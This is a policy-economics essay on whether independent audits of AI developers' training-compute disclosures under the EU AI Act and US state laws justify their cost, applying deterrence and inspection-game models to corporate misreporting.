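# Are Third-Party Audits of AI Developers' Compute and Training Disclosures Worth Their Cost?

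## What AI developers declare about compute, and who checks it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of the most capable models track it, partly for their own planning and partly because governments have begun to impose extra safety duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a certain amount. In the European Union, these developers must also report the amount to the European Commission. The figure comes from the developer's own records, which outsiders do not see. Independent auditors could check the figure against those records, but it is an open question whether this would justify their fee and some risk to trade secrets.

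### Operations, chips and runs

An AI model consists of many numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds data to the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Most of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count measures the total work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. The EU's legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at top speed to reach it in a week, and more in practice, because chips in real use run well below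 their top speed.

Companies record their compute use in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the usual type of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Converting GPU-hours into floating-point operations (FLOP) requires the chip's top speed and an assumption about what share of that speed it averaged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At half the chip's top speed, that is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million H100-hours.

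A training run is one such job, from when the chips start on it until they stop. Developers usually make many small experimental runs, then one very large "pre-training" run that gives the model its general abilities. Further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow, the latter adjusting the model according to its scores on practice tasks. A model's training compute is therefore the total for several runs, and someone has to decide which runs to count.

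Regulators would presumably prefer to sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. A developer can estimate compute at the planning stage because it has to reserve its chips before it starts. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler add that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and that an outside party, such as a cloud company renting out the chips, could confirm their use without seeing the model. They still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter before looking at a model more closely.

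Training compute has become harder to total since Heim and Koessler wrote. They advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. A year later, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages. They also noted that there is no standard way to measure compute across different training methods. The EU and California both count the later stages.

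### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, from an online edition of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026.

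*Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets this to mean that developers should estimate the expected total compute before the large pre-training run begins, so the number in a notification can be a forecast. The developer gives it to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describes how it arrived at the estimate. Erben and colleagues had proposed a fuller notification that included the length of training, the number and type of chips, their expected rate of use and the basic design of the model, so that the recipient could redo the calculation. The guidelines call for only the total and the method. They also do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

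A second duty covers more models but produces fewer documents for the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, on request. Annex XI of the Act sets out the contents, which include computational resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The public cannot see these files. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require the list to include compute figures.

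None of the three articles requires anyone to verify the number. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe calculation methods that allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation", which would make the number easier to check but leaves open who checks it. The Commission can look into a declaration itself, or it may accept the figure as filed. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and impose fines, and it may designate a model that the developer failed to notify.

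The gap is widest just below the threshold. A developer that estimates its total compute at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP does not notify the Commission, so the Commission has no figure to check. If the model is free and open-source, Article 53 exempts the developer from the technical documentation too, and the Act then requires no record of the compute. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the estimate, so an honest developer can still place its model on the wrong side of the threshold.

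### The United States

American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

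In California, developers determine for themselves whether their training compute brings them under the law. According to the bill analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, large developers must then publish a safety framework, produce transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. ZwillGen, another law firm, also lists assessments of catastrophic risk, which go to the state. Neither list includes a statement of training compute. In a comment on the signing page of the Governor of California (2025), experts who had advised the governor wrote that the law moves towards the principle of "trust but verify". For compute, the law relies on trust, because developers don't declare a figure that anyone could verify. The law does protect whistleblowers, and an employee who knows that a training run exceeded the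 threshold may be the most likely person to report a developer that wrongly treats itself as exempt.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026), but registration alone does not check their compute calculations.

The federal government once asked for more than either state. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As Heim and Koessler note, it also required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them, whatever the clusters were used for. President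 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A total, a list of runs, a division of chips

Every declaration now in force concerns a single model. Developers could disclose much more about their compute. Suppose a company uses 100 million H100-hours in a year: 20 million on the model it releases, 5 million on a large run that it abandons, 30 million on smaller experiments, 5 million on safety testing, and 40 million on answering customers' requests.

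*A total for one model* covers the 20 million hours, which convert to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the Commission's rate. This is the only kind of disclosure that is compulsory today, and only the EU requires it. It omits four-fifths of the company's computing, as the guidelines allow. They exclude compute for evaluations and red-teaming, and for research that improves a model only through what the staff learnt from it. They exclude the abandoned run for the same reason if the company kept nothing from it but lessons.

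*A list of runs* would also show the abandoned job. No law discussed here requires one, though the revoked executive order came closest because it covered "ongoing or planned" activities. The argument for a list is that some models stay inside the company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer can train a very capable system without having to declare it for a time.

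One disclosure, so far only proposed, would give the shares of a developer's chips that go to research, safety work and serving customers. Outsiders could then see whether a company that talks about safety also spends on it, which a total for a single model can't show. Developers volunteer little information of this kind. Erben and colleagues surveyed new models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning and found that only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods and compute allocation.

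A developer's total compute, its list of training runs and its division of chips between uses can each be false, and an auditor would need different evidence to check each one. To test a total, Erben and colleagues suggest calculating it once from the chips and once from the size of the model and its training data, then looking for a mismatch. This would not reveal a run missing from the list. To find one, the auditor has to account for the chips that the company says were doing something else, with the help of cloud companies' records, a register of large clusters, or insiders. Erben and colleagues doubted that comprehensive verification was feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. Checking the division of chips also depends on labels that the company supplies. The logs record which job ran and for how long, but whether a job was "safety work" is a matter of judgement.

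Misreporting here means declaring a false figure or leaving out a run. It does not include a developer choosing the most favourable reading of an unclear rule, such as one on which experiments count. An auditor may object to that reading without having found any misreporting.

### Who could check, and when it would pay

Three arrangements for checking disclosures differ in who may inspect the developer's records. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the state compares a disclosure with records that are not public. In a procurement-style audit, a customer checks its supplier's records under a right granted by contract or purchasing law. In a regulatory inspection, a public authority checks the records under statutory powers backed by sanctions. A researcher's estimate of a model's compute from its published test scores may be useful, but it is not an audit or inspection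 of any of these kinds because the researcher never sees the records.

An audit is useful if it corrects a false declaration or if the prospect of it keeps the developer honest. The benefit depends on how often developers would otherwise misreport, how reliably auditors would notice, and how much harm an uncorrected figure would do. The net value of auditing is the harm avoided minus the auditor's fee, the developer's staff time, any delay to a release, and the risk that secrets leak. It can be negative even with competent auditors if developers would have told the truth anyway or if nobody acts on the audited figure.

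The EU threshold shows why that last condition matters. A developer that reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^25 keeps all its duties, so an auditor who uncovers the lie changes little. The lie could still matter if the developer contests its classification, because the Commission then considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 instead of 1.2 × 10^25 tells a smaller lie but escapes the presumption, and it owes none of the additional duties unless the Commission finds the model by another route.

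## Economic models of when an audit pays

A developer that understates its compute to stay below the EU threshold saves the cost of the extra duties but risks a fine. Economists have studied this sort of choice since the 1960s, mostly in crime, tax and lending. Their models lead to different advice largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether the auditor can commit in advance to an audit rate and whether the auditor is honest.

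### The audit rate that deters

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence yields Y and the offender pays a penalty f with probability p, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, U equals the amount of money, so the expected utility is Y − pf.

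A false compute disclosure costs the developer something only if two things happen. An auditor has to examine that disclosure, which has probability p (the audit rate), and the auditor has to find and report the falsehood, which has probability d (the detection rate). The chance of paying the penalty F is therefore p × d, and a developer that gains g from the lie can expect g − pdF overall. Honesty is at least as good when

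p × d × F ≥ g, or equivalently p ≥ g / (d × F).

In this example, misreporting one model's compute is worth €30 million to the developer, and an audit catches 60% of false figures. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has measured either quantity. F is the highest fine the AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

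| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Audit rate needed if the fine is the maximum | Audit rate needed if the fine is a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 83% | no rate is enough |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 17% | no rate is enough |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 4.2% | 42% |

A company with €40 billion in turnover tells the truth if it expects about one in 24 disclosures to be audited. A company with €200 million in turnover would lie even if it were certain to be audited, because it would gain €30 million from lying and face a 60% chance of a €15 million fine, an expected loss of €9 million. Under these assumptions, the fine can deter only companies with a turnover above about €1.7 billion.

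In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the gain even when caught. This overstates the developer's payoff if the Commission makes it carry out the duties it had avoided. If a caught developer loses g and also pays F, the condition becomes p ≥ g / (d × (g + F)). The required rate for the large company is almost unchanged at 4.1%, and the rate for the small one is 111%, which is still impossible.

The last column of the table may be closer to practice than the one before it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of investigations by European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023. Only 1.3% ended in a fine, and many of those fines were later reduced considerably. The count covers all investigations, presumably including those that found nothing wrong, so it does not measure how often a proven lie goes unpunished. But it suggests that a developer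 would not expect to pay the legal maximum. However, F also includes other losses from exposure, such as lost customers, which for a small developer could exceed the fine.

### Why not simply raise the fine?

Since only the product of the three numbers matters, a tenfold fine would allow a tenth of the audits. Becker argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a probability of punishment close to zero and a penalty high enough to make up for it, because catching people uses up labour and equipment while a fine only transfers money.

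Becker thought that real offenders like risk rather than being indifferent to it, at least in the range of penalties they face. In his framework, this follows from early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the number of offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. A remote chance of a ruinous fine would therefore deter such offenders less than the formula implies. But data on crimes like robbery and car theft are weak evidence about the board of an AI company, which might well be averse to risk. In that case the formula overstates the number of audits needed.

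In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) accepted that the expected punishment is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to $100. But he objected that an offender also chooses how large an offence to commit. If a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if any false figure brings the maximum fine, a developer that has decided to hide 5% of its compute faces no larger fine for hiding half of it. The expected penalty therefore has to rise with the gain from the offence.

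Stigler also noted that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the difference between the punishment the guilty expect and the punishment the innocent expect. Compute audits could have this effect, since an auditor's reconstruction may disagree with an honest figure. Suppose audits wrongly condemn a truthful developer with probability a. An honest developer then expects to pay p × a × F in fines, and the deterrence condition becomes p × (d − a) × F ≥ g. If a is 5%, the large company's required audit rate rises only from 4.2% to 4.5%, but each honest developer of that size now faces an expected fine of €2.7 million per disclosure. That is more than an audit costs under any assumption used below, and at a given audit rate it grows in proportion to F.

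### Which disclosures to check

So far every disclosure has had the same chance of an audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports are worth checking when checks cost money. "Costly state verification" means that one party knows the outcome and the other must pay to learn it. His main example is a firm with an uncertain project and an outside investor. Before either knows the return, they sign a contract that sets what the firm will pay in each case and which cases will lead to an inspection.

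The best contract in his model looks like ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed sum, and if it pays, nobody inspects its books. If it says it can't pay, an inspection establishes its true return and it pays less. A firm with a good return has no reason to claim it can't pay, since the inspection would expose it. It also can't gain by misstating its return while paying the fixed sum, because the sum doesn't depend on the return. Money is therefore spent on inspections only when a firm reports a low return.

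For compute thresholds, accepting the extra duties corresponds to paying the fixed sum. A developer seldom has a reason to pretend that it has crossed 10^25 FLOP, so auditing those that admit to crossing it reveals little. The more suspicious developers are those that put their compute just below the threshold. In the EU, these developers file nothing with the Commission, so an auditor following Townsend's rule would first need another way to list the companies to check.

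Other disclosures create the opposite incentive. If developers had to publish the share of their chips that goes to safety work, they would be tempted to overstate it, and auditors would need to check the high claims. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a problem with this structure, in which someone divides a good among several claimants but can audit only some of them, and every claimant wants as much as possible. The best scheme randomly audits selected claimants and departs from the division that would otherwise be ideal. For AI developers, this would mean giving slightly less credit for unverified claims when auditors are scarce.

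Townsend's result rests on strong assumptions. In his model, inspection always reveals the truth (d = 1), both parties stick to the contract and, as he notes, there are no independent auditors. He also first assumed that a given report either always or never leads to an inspection. Later in the article he allowed random inspection and found that it could make one party better off without hurting the other, which he called "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

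Suppose twenty developers, each with a turnover of €40 billion, all claim to be just below the threshold. If an audit costs €2 million, auditing all of them costs €40 million. Auditing one at random costs €2 million and gives each company a 5% chance of an audit, slightly above the 4.2% needed to deter a false claim. As in Becker's formula, the saving depends on a large fine. If each company had a turnover of €2 billion, the fine would be smaller and the auditor would have to audit seventeen of the twenty.

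Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, gave the general result for a collector who wants a payment from someone whose wealth he does not know. The collector chooses in advance what people pay before an audit, what they pay after one, and how likely an audit is at each declared level of wealth. In the efficient schemes, audits are random and become less likely as declared wealth rises. Border and Sobel assume that both sides are indifferent to risk and allow only monetary incentives, so the collector cannot threaten prison. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, narrowed the set of schemes a collector needs to consider and recovered the earlier insights from the smaller set.

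The efficient schemes also include a rebate after an audit. Such a reward for honesty can add to the deterrent when the law caps the fine. Suppose a developer receives R whenever an audit finds nothing wrong. A truthful developer can expect p × R. A lying one also collects R if the auditor misses the lie, so it can expect p × (1 − d) × R. The difference, p × d × R, adds to the deterrent, and the condition becomes p × d × (F + R) ≥ g. For the company with €200 million in turnover, whose fine cannot exceed €15 million, a reward of €35 million would be just enough if an audit were certain. A government is unlikely to pay each small developer €35 million for telling the truth, but it could offer a smaller reward, such as refunding the cost of an audit that finds no fault.

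### When nobody has promised to audit

In all these models, the auditor sets an audit rate before the developer files and then keeps to it. Keeping to it is hard because, if the threat of an audit works, every declaration is true and each €2 million audit finds nothing. Whoever controls the budget will be tempted to cut it, and developers can foresee that.

Game theorists model the situation without such a promise as an inspection game. The developer chooses whether to misreport and the inspector chooses whether to audit, neither knowing what the other has done. An audit costs the inspector c, and catching a misreport is worth B to the inspector in reputation, budget or public benefit. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector never audits, the developer misreports, so the inspector would do better to audit. But if the inspector always audits, the developer reports truthfully and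 the audits are wasted. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing strategy.

The developer is indifferent between truth and lying when g = p × d × F. The inspector is indifferent between auditing and staying at home when the expected value of a catch, q × d × B, equals the cost c, where q is the misreporting rate. Solving the two equations gives

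p* = g / (d × F) and q* = c / (d × B).

With the earlier figures for a developer with €40 billion in turnover, p* is again 4.2%. If an audit costs €2 million and catching a false disclosure is worth €100 million to the inspector, q* is 2 / (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3%, so one disclosure in thirty is false. This solution holds only if dF exceeds g and dB exceeds c. The first condition fails for the company with €200 million in turnover, so it always misreports despite the fines, and the inspector always audits.

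In this model, a larger fine reduces how often the inspector audits but not how often developers misreport. Doubling the fine to €2.4 billion lowers the audit rate p* from 4.2% to 2.1% and leaves the misreporting rate q* at 3.3%. The larger fine deters lying at first, so audits find less and the inspector audits less often, until lying is as attractive as it was before. Only changes on the inspector's side of the game reduce misreporting. Cutting the cost of an audit from €2 million to €500,000 lowers q* to 0.8%, while raising the detection rate to 90% instead lowers it to 2.2%.

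This result depends on B being independent of F. If the inspector keeps the fines it collects, it values a catch at F, and q* becomes c / (d × F), or about 0.3% in the example. The usual objection to this arrangement is that it gives inspectors a reason to find fault with honest companies. The model also fits poorly with an industry of perhaps a dozen large developers, which do not decide at random whether to lie. It is easier to treat q* as the inspector's threshold for auditing a given filing. If the inspector thinks the probability that the filing is false is below 3.3%, an audit is not worth its price.

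### Announcing the audit rate

If the inspector instead commits in advance to a published audit rate slightly above 4.2%, lying is no longer profitable and misreporting falls from 3.3% to zero. The audits cost practically the same as before, about €83,000 per disclosure (4.2% of €2 million), so the improvement comes from the commitment alone. Penalties also regain the role Becker gave them, because a committed inspector can respond to a higher fine by announcing a lower audit rate, and developers will still tell the truth. A government that plans to raise fines should therefore know whether its inspectors have really committed to an audit rate, because without that commitment higher fines will not make disclosures more accurate.

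The inspector announces the inspection rate but not which companies will be inspected, because a company that knew it was not on this year's list would have nothing to fear.

An auditor that announces an audit rate also needs the budget to carry it out. In *Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) observed that models of this kind had neglected how auditors implement a target rate, and that different ways of drawing the sample require different budgets. Suppose the target is 5% for the twenty developers in the earlier example. An auditor that decides separately for each company, with a one-in-twenty chance each time, will carry out no audits in 36% of years and three or more in about 8%, so it has to keep enough money in reserve for several audits. Drawing exactly one name each year gives every company the same 5% chance for a fixed €2 million. Yim warns that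 an oversized reserve ties up money that could be better spent elsewhere, and proposes a bounded form of random sampling that is meant to keep the committed budget small. This method also allows the sample to depend on "red flags" in what companies report.

Lin and colleagues apply the comparison between secret and announced audits to an AI problem, though not to compute. European law lets people demand that a company delete their data, but a model trained on the data retains traces of it. "Machine unlearning" is a set of techniques for removing those traces without retraining the whole model. Unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it incompletely. In their game, the company decides how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor decides how many tests to run. Each test may miss a violation, but the chance of detection rises with the number of tests and with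 how much of the data's influence remains. A company that fails any test pays a fine and has to finish the unlearning.

When the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, the game has a single equilibrium, much as in the inspection game. The auditor's total payoff is always higher if it announces the number in advance. Lin and colleagues conclude that regulators should reconsider their habit of unannounced and undisclosed inspections.

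In this model, announcing audits can make companies less compliant. The auditor's payoff combines the money left from fines after paying for the tests with the public's interest in thorough deletion. If the auditor gives enough weight to the money, it uses the announcement to commit to fewer tests than it would have run in secret. Companies then comply less, but the auditor is still better off because it saves on testing and collects more in fines. This is "cost-effective" for the auditor, but by Becker's reckoning the fines are only a transfer, so the public gains nothing from them.

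The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 2,549% in the auditor's payoff, also deserves caution. It compares announced audits with an older approach in which the auditor ignores how the company will react, not with secret audits by an equally strategic auditor. The experiment used a model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, so the size of the effect does not carry over to an AI developer with billions of euros at stake. The direction of the effect agrees with the simpler inspection game, which gives some reason to trust it.

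The simpler formulas would improve if they let the probability of detection, d, rise with the size of the violation, as the unlearning model does. A constant d implies that an auditor is as likely to notice a 5% understatement as a 50% one. Because d rises in their model, Lin and colleagues find cases in which the auditor does best to run fewer tests as violations become more serious. A developer that understates its compute will presumably choose an amount that an auditor could mistake for ordinary error, and that amount could be large, since the Commission's guidelines tolerate an error of 30%.

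### Auditors who can be bought

The detection rate, d, covers two steps, finding a false figure and reporting it. If an auditor finds 80% of false figures but reports only 75% of those, d is 0.6. Whether an auditor reports what it finds depends on its incentives, which can get worse as the fine goes up.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) modelled shareholders who rely on an auditor's reports because the manager knows more about the firm than they do. The auditor and the manager can collude. Auditors in the model are useful precisely when the manager has a lot to lose, but a harsher punishment also raises the bribe he is willing to offer, and so the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Maximum deterrence is therefore undesirable in this model, even if the law places no limit on punishment.

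A rough calculation with the figures above shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an auditor on a fee of €2 million discovers a misreport that would bring the developer a fine of €1.2 billion, and a back-check (a second, independent audit) would expose both with a probability of 10%. The developer would pay up to €1.08 billion for the auditor's silence, since it would escape the fine nine times out of ten. For the auditor to refuse on purely financial grounds, exposure would have to cost it €10.8 billion, which is more than an audit firm is likely to have. If the fine were €60 million, exposure would have to cost the auditor €540 million.

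Outright bribery is unlikely, partly because individual auditors can go to prison for it, a risk the calculation leaves out. A developer could more subtly offer next year's audit or a consulting contract, but these are worth far less than a billion euros. Even so, the model cannot treat d as fixed while the fine F rises. If the prospect of a €1.2 billion fine led auditors to report only a tenth of what they found, d would fall from 0.6 to 0.08, and the audit rate needed for deterrence would rise from 4.2% to 31%.

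Kofman and Lawarrée distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. The best contract may use external auditors at random. A developer's own compliance staff resemble the internal auditors fairly closely. A third-party auditor whom the developer selects and pays falls between the two, and the model gives no reason to assume that such an auditor won't collude just because it is called "external".

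### Auditors paid by the catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, found that rewarding auditors for speaking up, to counter the temptation to stay silent, can be self-defeating. They studied "regulatory markets", a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private firms to check their compliance. The checks in the model concern unsafe development rather than false compute figures, but the problem of paying the checker is the same.

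Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. The investment costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 0.6 probability of catching an unsafe company. Without it, the regulator catches none. Companies see the regulator's choice and then decide how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator has invested. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

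Bova and colleagues use the term bounty incentives for a scheme in which the government pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. When a good regulator supervises a company that behaves well only under supervision, it catches nobody and earns nothing. It therefore loses the 1 unit it invested, while a regulator that didn't invest loses nothing. This holds however large the bounty is, so good regulators disappear and the companies go back to being unsafe.

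With vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator a flat amount, 1.2 units in the main example, and takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed a violation. The good regulator keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2 units. The poor one misses its client's violation, has to return the payment and ends up with nothing. Investing is now the better choice, and most of the unsafe behaviour that society would want to prevent disappears. Some remains because regulators sometimes become complacent and companies then relapse.

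The inspection game also shows the problem with bounties. An auditor whose only income is a bounty of B per catch breaks even when q × d × B = c, which holds when the misreporting rate q equals q*. With a bounty of €100 million, the auditor goes out of business unless at least 3.3% of disclosures are false. Bova and colleagues add that bounties would tempt private regulators to invent or exaggerate violations, and that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the most credit to the auditors who expose the most wrongdoing.

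One weakness of vigilant pay, which its designers acknowledge, is that somebody has to discover the violations the auditor missed, so the government needs its own ability to monitor AI companies. The model assumes that this discovery happens. For compute disclosures, discovery would require back-checks, whistleblowers or a later incident, and if none of these exposes the violation, a lazy auditor keeps its fee. Private firms may also be reluctant to enter a business in which one missed violation can cost them their income.

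### From deterrence to net value

An audit scheme can cost more than it is worth even if it deters every lie. To compare benefits with costs, let H be the social harm from one uncorrected misreport, q0 the misreporting rate without audits, and q1 the rate with them.

Without audits, the expected harm per disclosure is q0 × H. With audits, a share q1 of disclosures is false, and the auditor catches and corrects a fraction p × d of those, which leaves harm of q1 × (1 − pd) × H. The difference between the two is the benefit. Subtracting the expected cost of the audit, p × c, and the side costs s, such as leaked secrets and delayed releases, gives the net value per disclosure:

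N = [q0 − q1(1 − pd)] × H − pc − s.

The benefit is the harm avoided because developers lie less, (q0 − q1) × H, plus the harm avoided because the auditor catches lies, q1 × pd × H. The first part can be large even with very few audits, as long as the deterrence condition holds. When it fails, as for the company with €200 million in turnover, q1 equals q0 and only the second part is left. The scheme then has a positive value only if the harm each audit is expected to prevent by catching lies, q0 × d × H, exceeds the cost per audit, c + s/p.

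An audit scheme can't prevent more harm than misreporting would cause without it, so N never exceeds q0 × H − pc − s, where q0 is the rate of misreporting without audits. If q0 is zero, N is negative even for a perfect scheme. Low misreporting in an audited industry could mean that the audits work or that nobody needed them. Telling these apart requires an estimate of q0, which no one can observe once the industry is audited.

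Fines are transfers, so they do not appear in N and matter only through their effect on q1. The costs that audits impose on honest companies count toward N as part of s. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies tend to overlook these costs because they fall on other people's budgets, and he wanted innocent defendants reimbursed.

It is harder to decide whether to subtract the developer's gain from H. Becker defined the net damage of an offence as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender, but Stigler doubted that society puts any value on gains from murder or arson. Becker's definition has some merit for compute disclosures, because part of what a misreporting developer saves is real work, such as model evaluations and paperwork. An audit cannot be worth more than the rule it supports. If the duties cost €30 million to carry out and prevent only €10 million of harm, society loses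 by enforcing them, and better audits would increase the loss.

The formula also assumes that a caught misreport does no harm. That is reasonable if the audit takes place before the model's release. An audit a year later may correct the record only after most of the harm has happened, in which case q1 × pd × H overstates the benefit.

The required audit rate is proportional to g, so if a false declaration is worth €300 million instead of €30 million, the large company's rate rises from 4.2% to 42%. If auditors instead catch 20% of false figures rather than 60%, it rises from 4.2% to 12.5%. With both changes, no audit rate is enough. The models take these quantities as given. Bova and colleagues use a detection rate of 0.6 in their examples but acknowledge that it is unclear what rate a real market of private regulators would achieve. Becker leaves the harm function unspecified, and Lin and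 colleagues assume weights of one half each for money and compliance. The values of g, d and H have to come from evidence about AI companies, their records and how governments use the figures.

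## What a developer gains by misreporting

In the last section's examples, every company gained €30 million from a false figure. The real gain depends on how close a developer's total compute is to a threshold. A company at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can escape California's law altogether by underreporting its total by 10%, while one at 5 × 10^26 would have to hide four-fifths of its compute.

### How many models are near a threshold

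Public counts of large models come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models and their estimated compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that at the end of 2024 the database showed around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. By April 2025 there were about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much compute the industry would have and how it would divide that compute among models of different sizes. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth, with 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

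On Kumar and Manning's medians, about half the models above the EU threshold in 2028 will be more than ten times over it, and their developers will gain nothing from a small understatement. Developers just above the threshold may not stay there for long. The Commission allows a 30% tolerance, so a developer can declare 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and remain within the margin if its true figure is 1.29 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind leading models. At that pace, a developer's largest run would grow from 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. A company growing that fast would gain only a short delay by lying, since its next large model will need the same safety staff and procedures anyway. The motive lasts longer for a company that can't afford to grow, or for one that releases many mid-sized models.

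In the EU, such a company mainly saves the cost of the extra safety duties. Open-source developers have more to lose, because if their model is classed as having systemic risk, they also lose their exemptions from technical documentation and from appointing an EU representative. Delay could cost more than any of this. For a company with €40 billion in turnover whose new model would add 5% to weekly sales, each week of extra testing before release would postpone about €38 million in revenue, more than the €30 million assumed earlier. But the company may not avoid these duties by staying below the threshold. The European Commission says it can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

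Developers appear to gain less by misreporting in the United States. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires little of a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The developer's transparency report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Larger developers have the heavier duties described earlier, but the legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

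Smaller companies also face compute thresholds. In the EU, training compute above 10^23 FLOP is one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this test applies only to downstream companies, not to the original developer. A modifier could therefore gain from understating its own compute or overstating the original's.

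### Rivals, investors and promises to slow down

A developer may also want to hide its plans from competitors, since a notification filed before training reveals how large the next model will be. It can usually do this by not publishing them. Developers publish so little that Epoch AI has had to estimate the compute of several models without enough information from their makers. Lying to a regulator protects the plans further only if the developer expects the regulator to leak them, and the Commission has a legal duty of confidentiality.

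Limits on research compute would give far more developers a motive to misreport. Some proposals for pacing AI development would require developers to cap the chip time they spend on research. The company in the earlier example used 100 million GPU-hours in a year, 30 million of them on experiments. Under a cap of 20 million, it could keep its whole research programme by relabelling 10 million hours as customer service or safety testing. At $2 per GPU-hour, those hours would cost $20 million, and the research may be worth much more than that to the company. Every developer whose plans exceed the cap has this motive, even if it is far above 10^26 FLOP.

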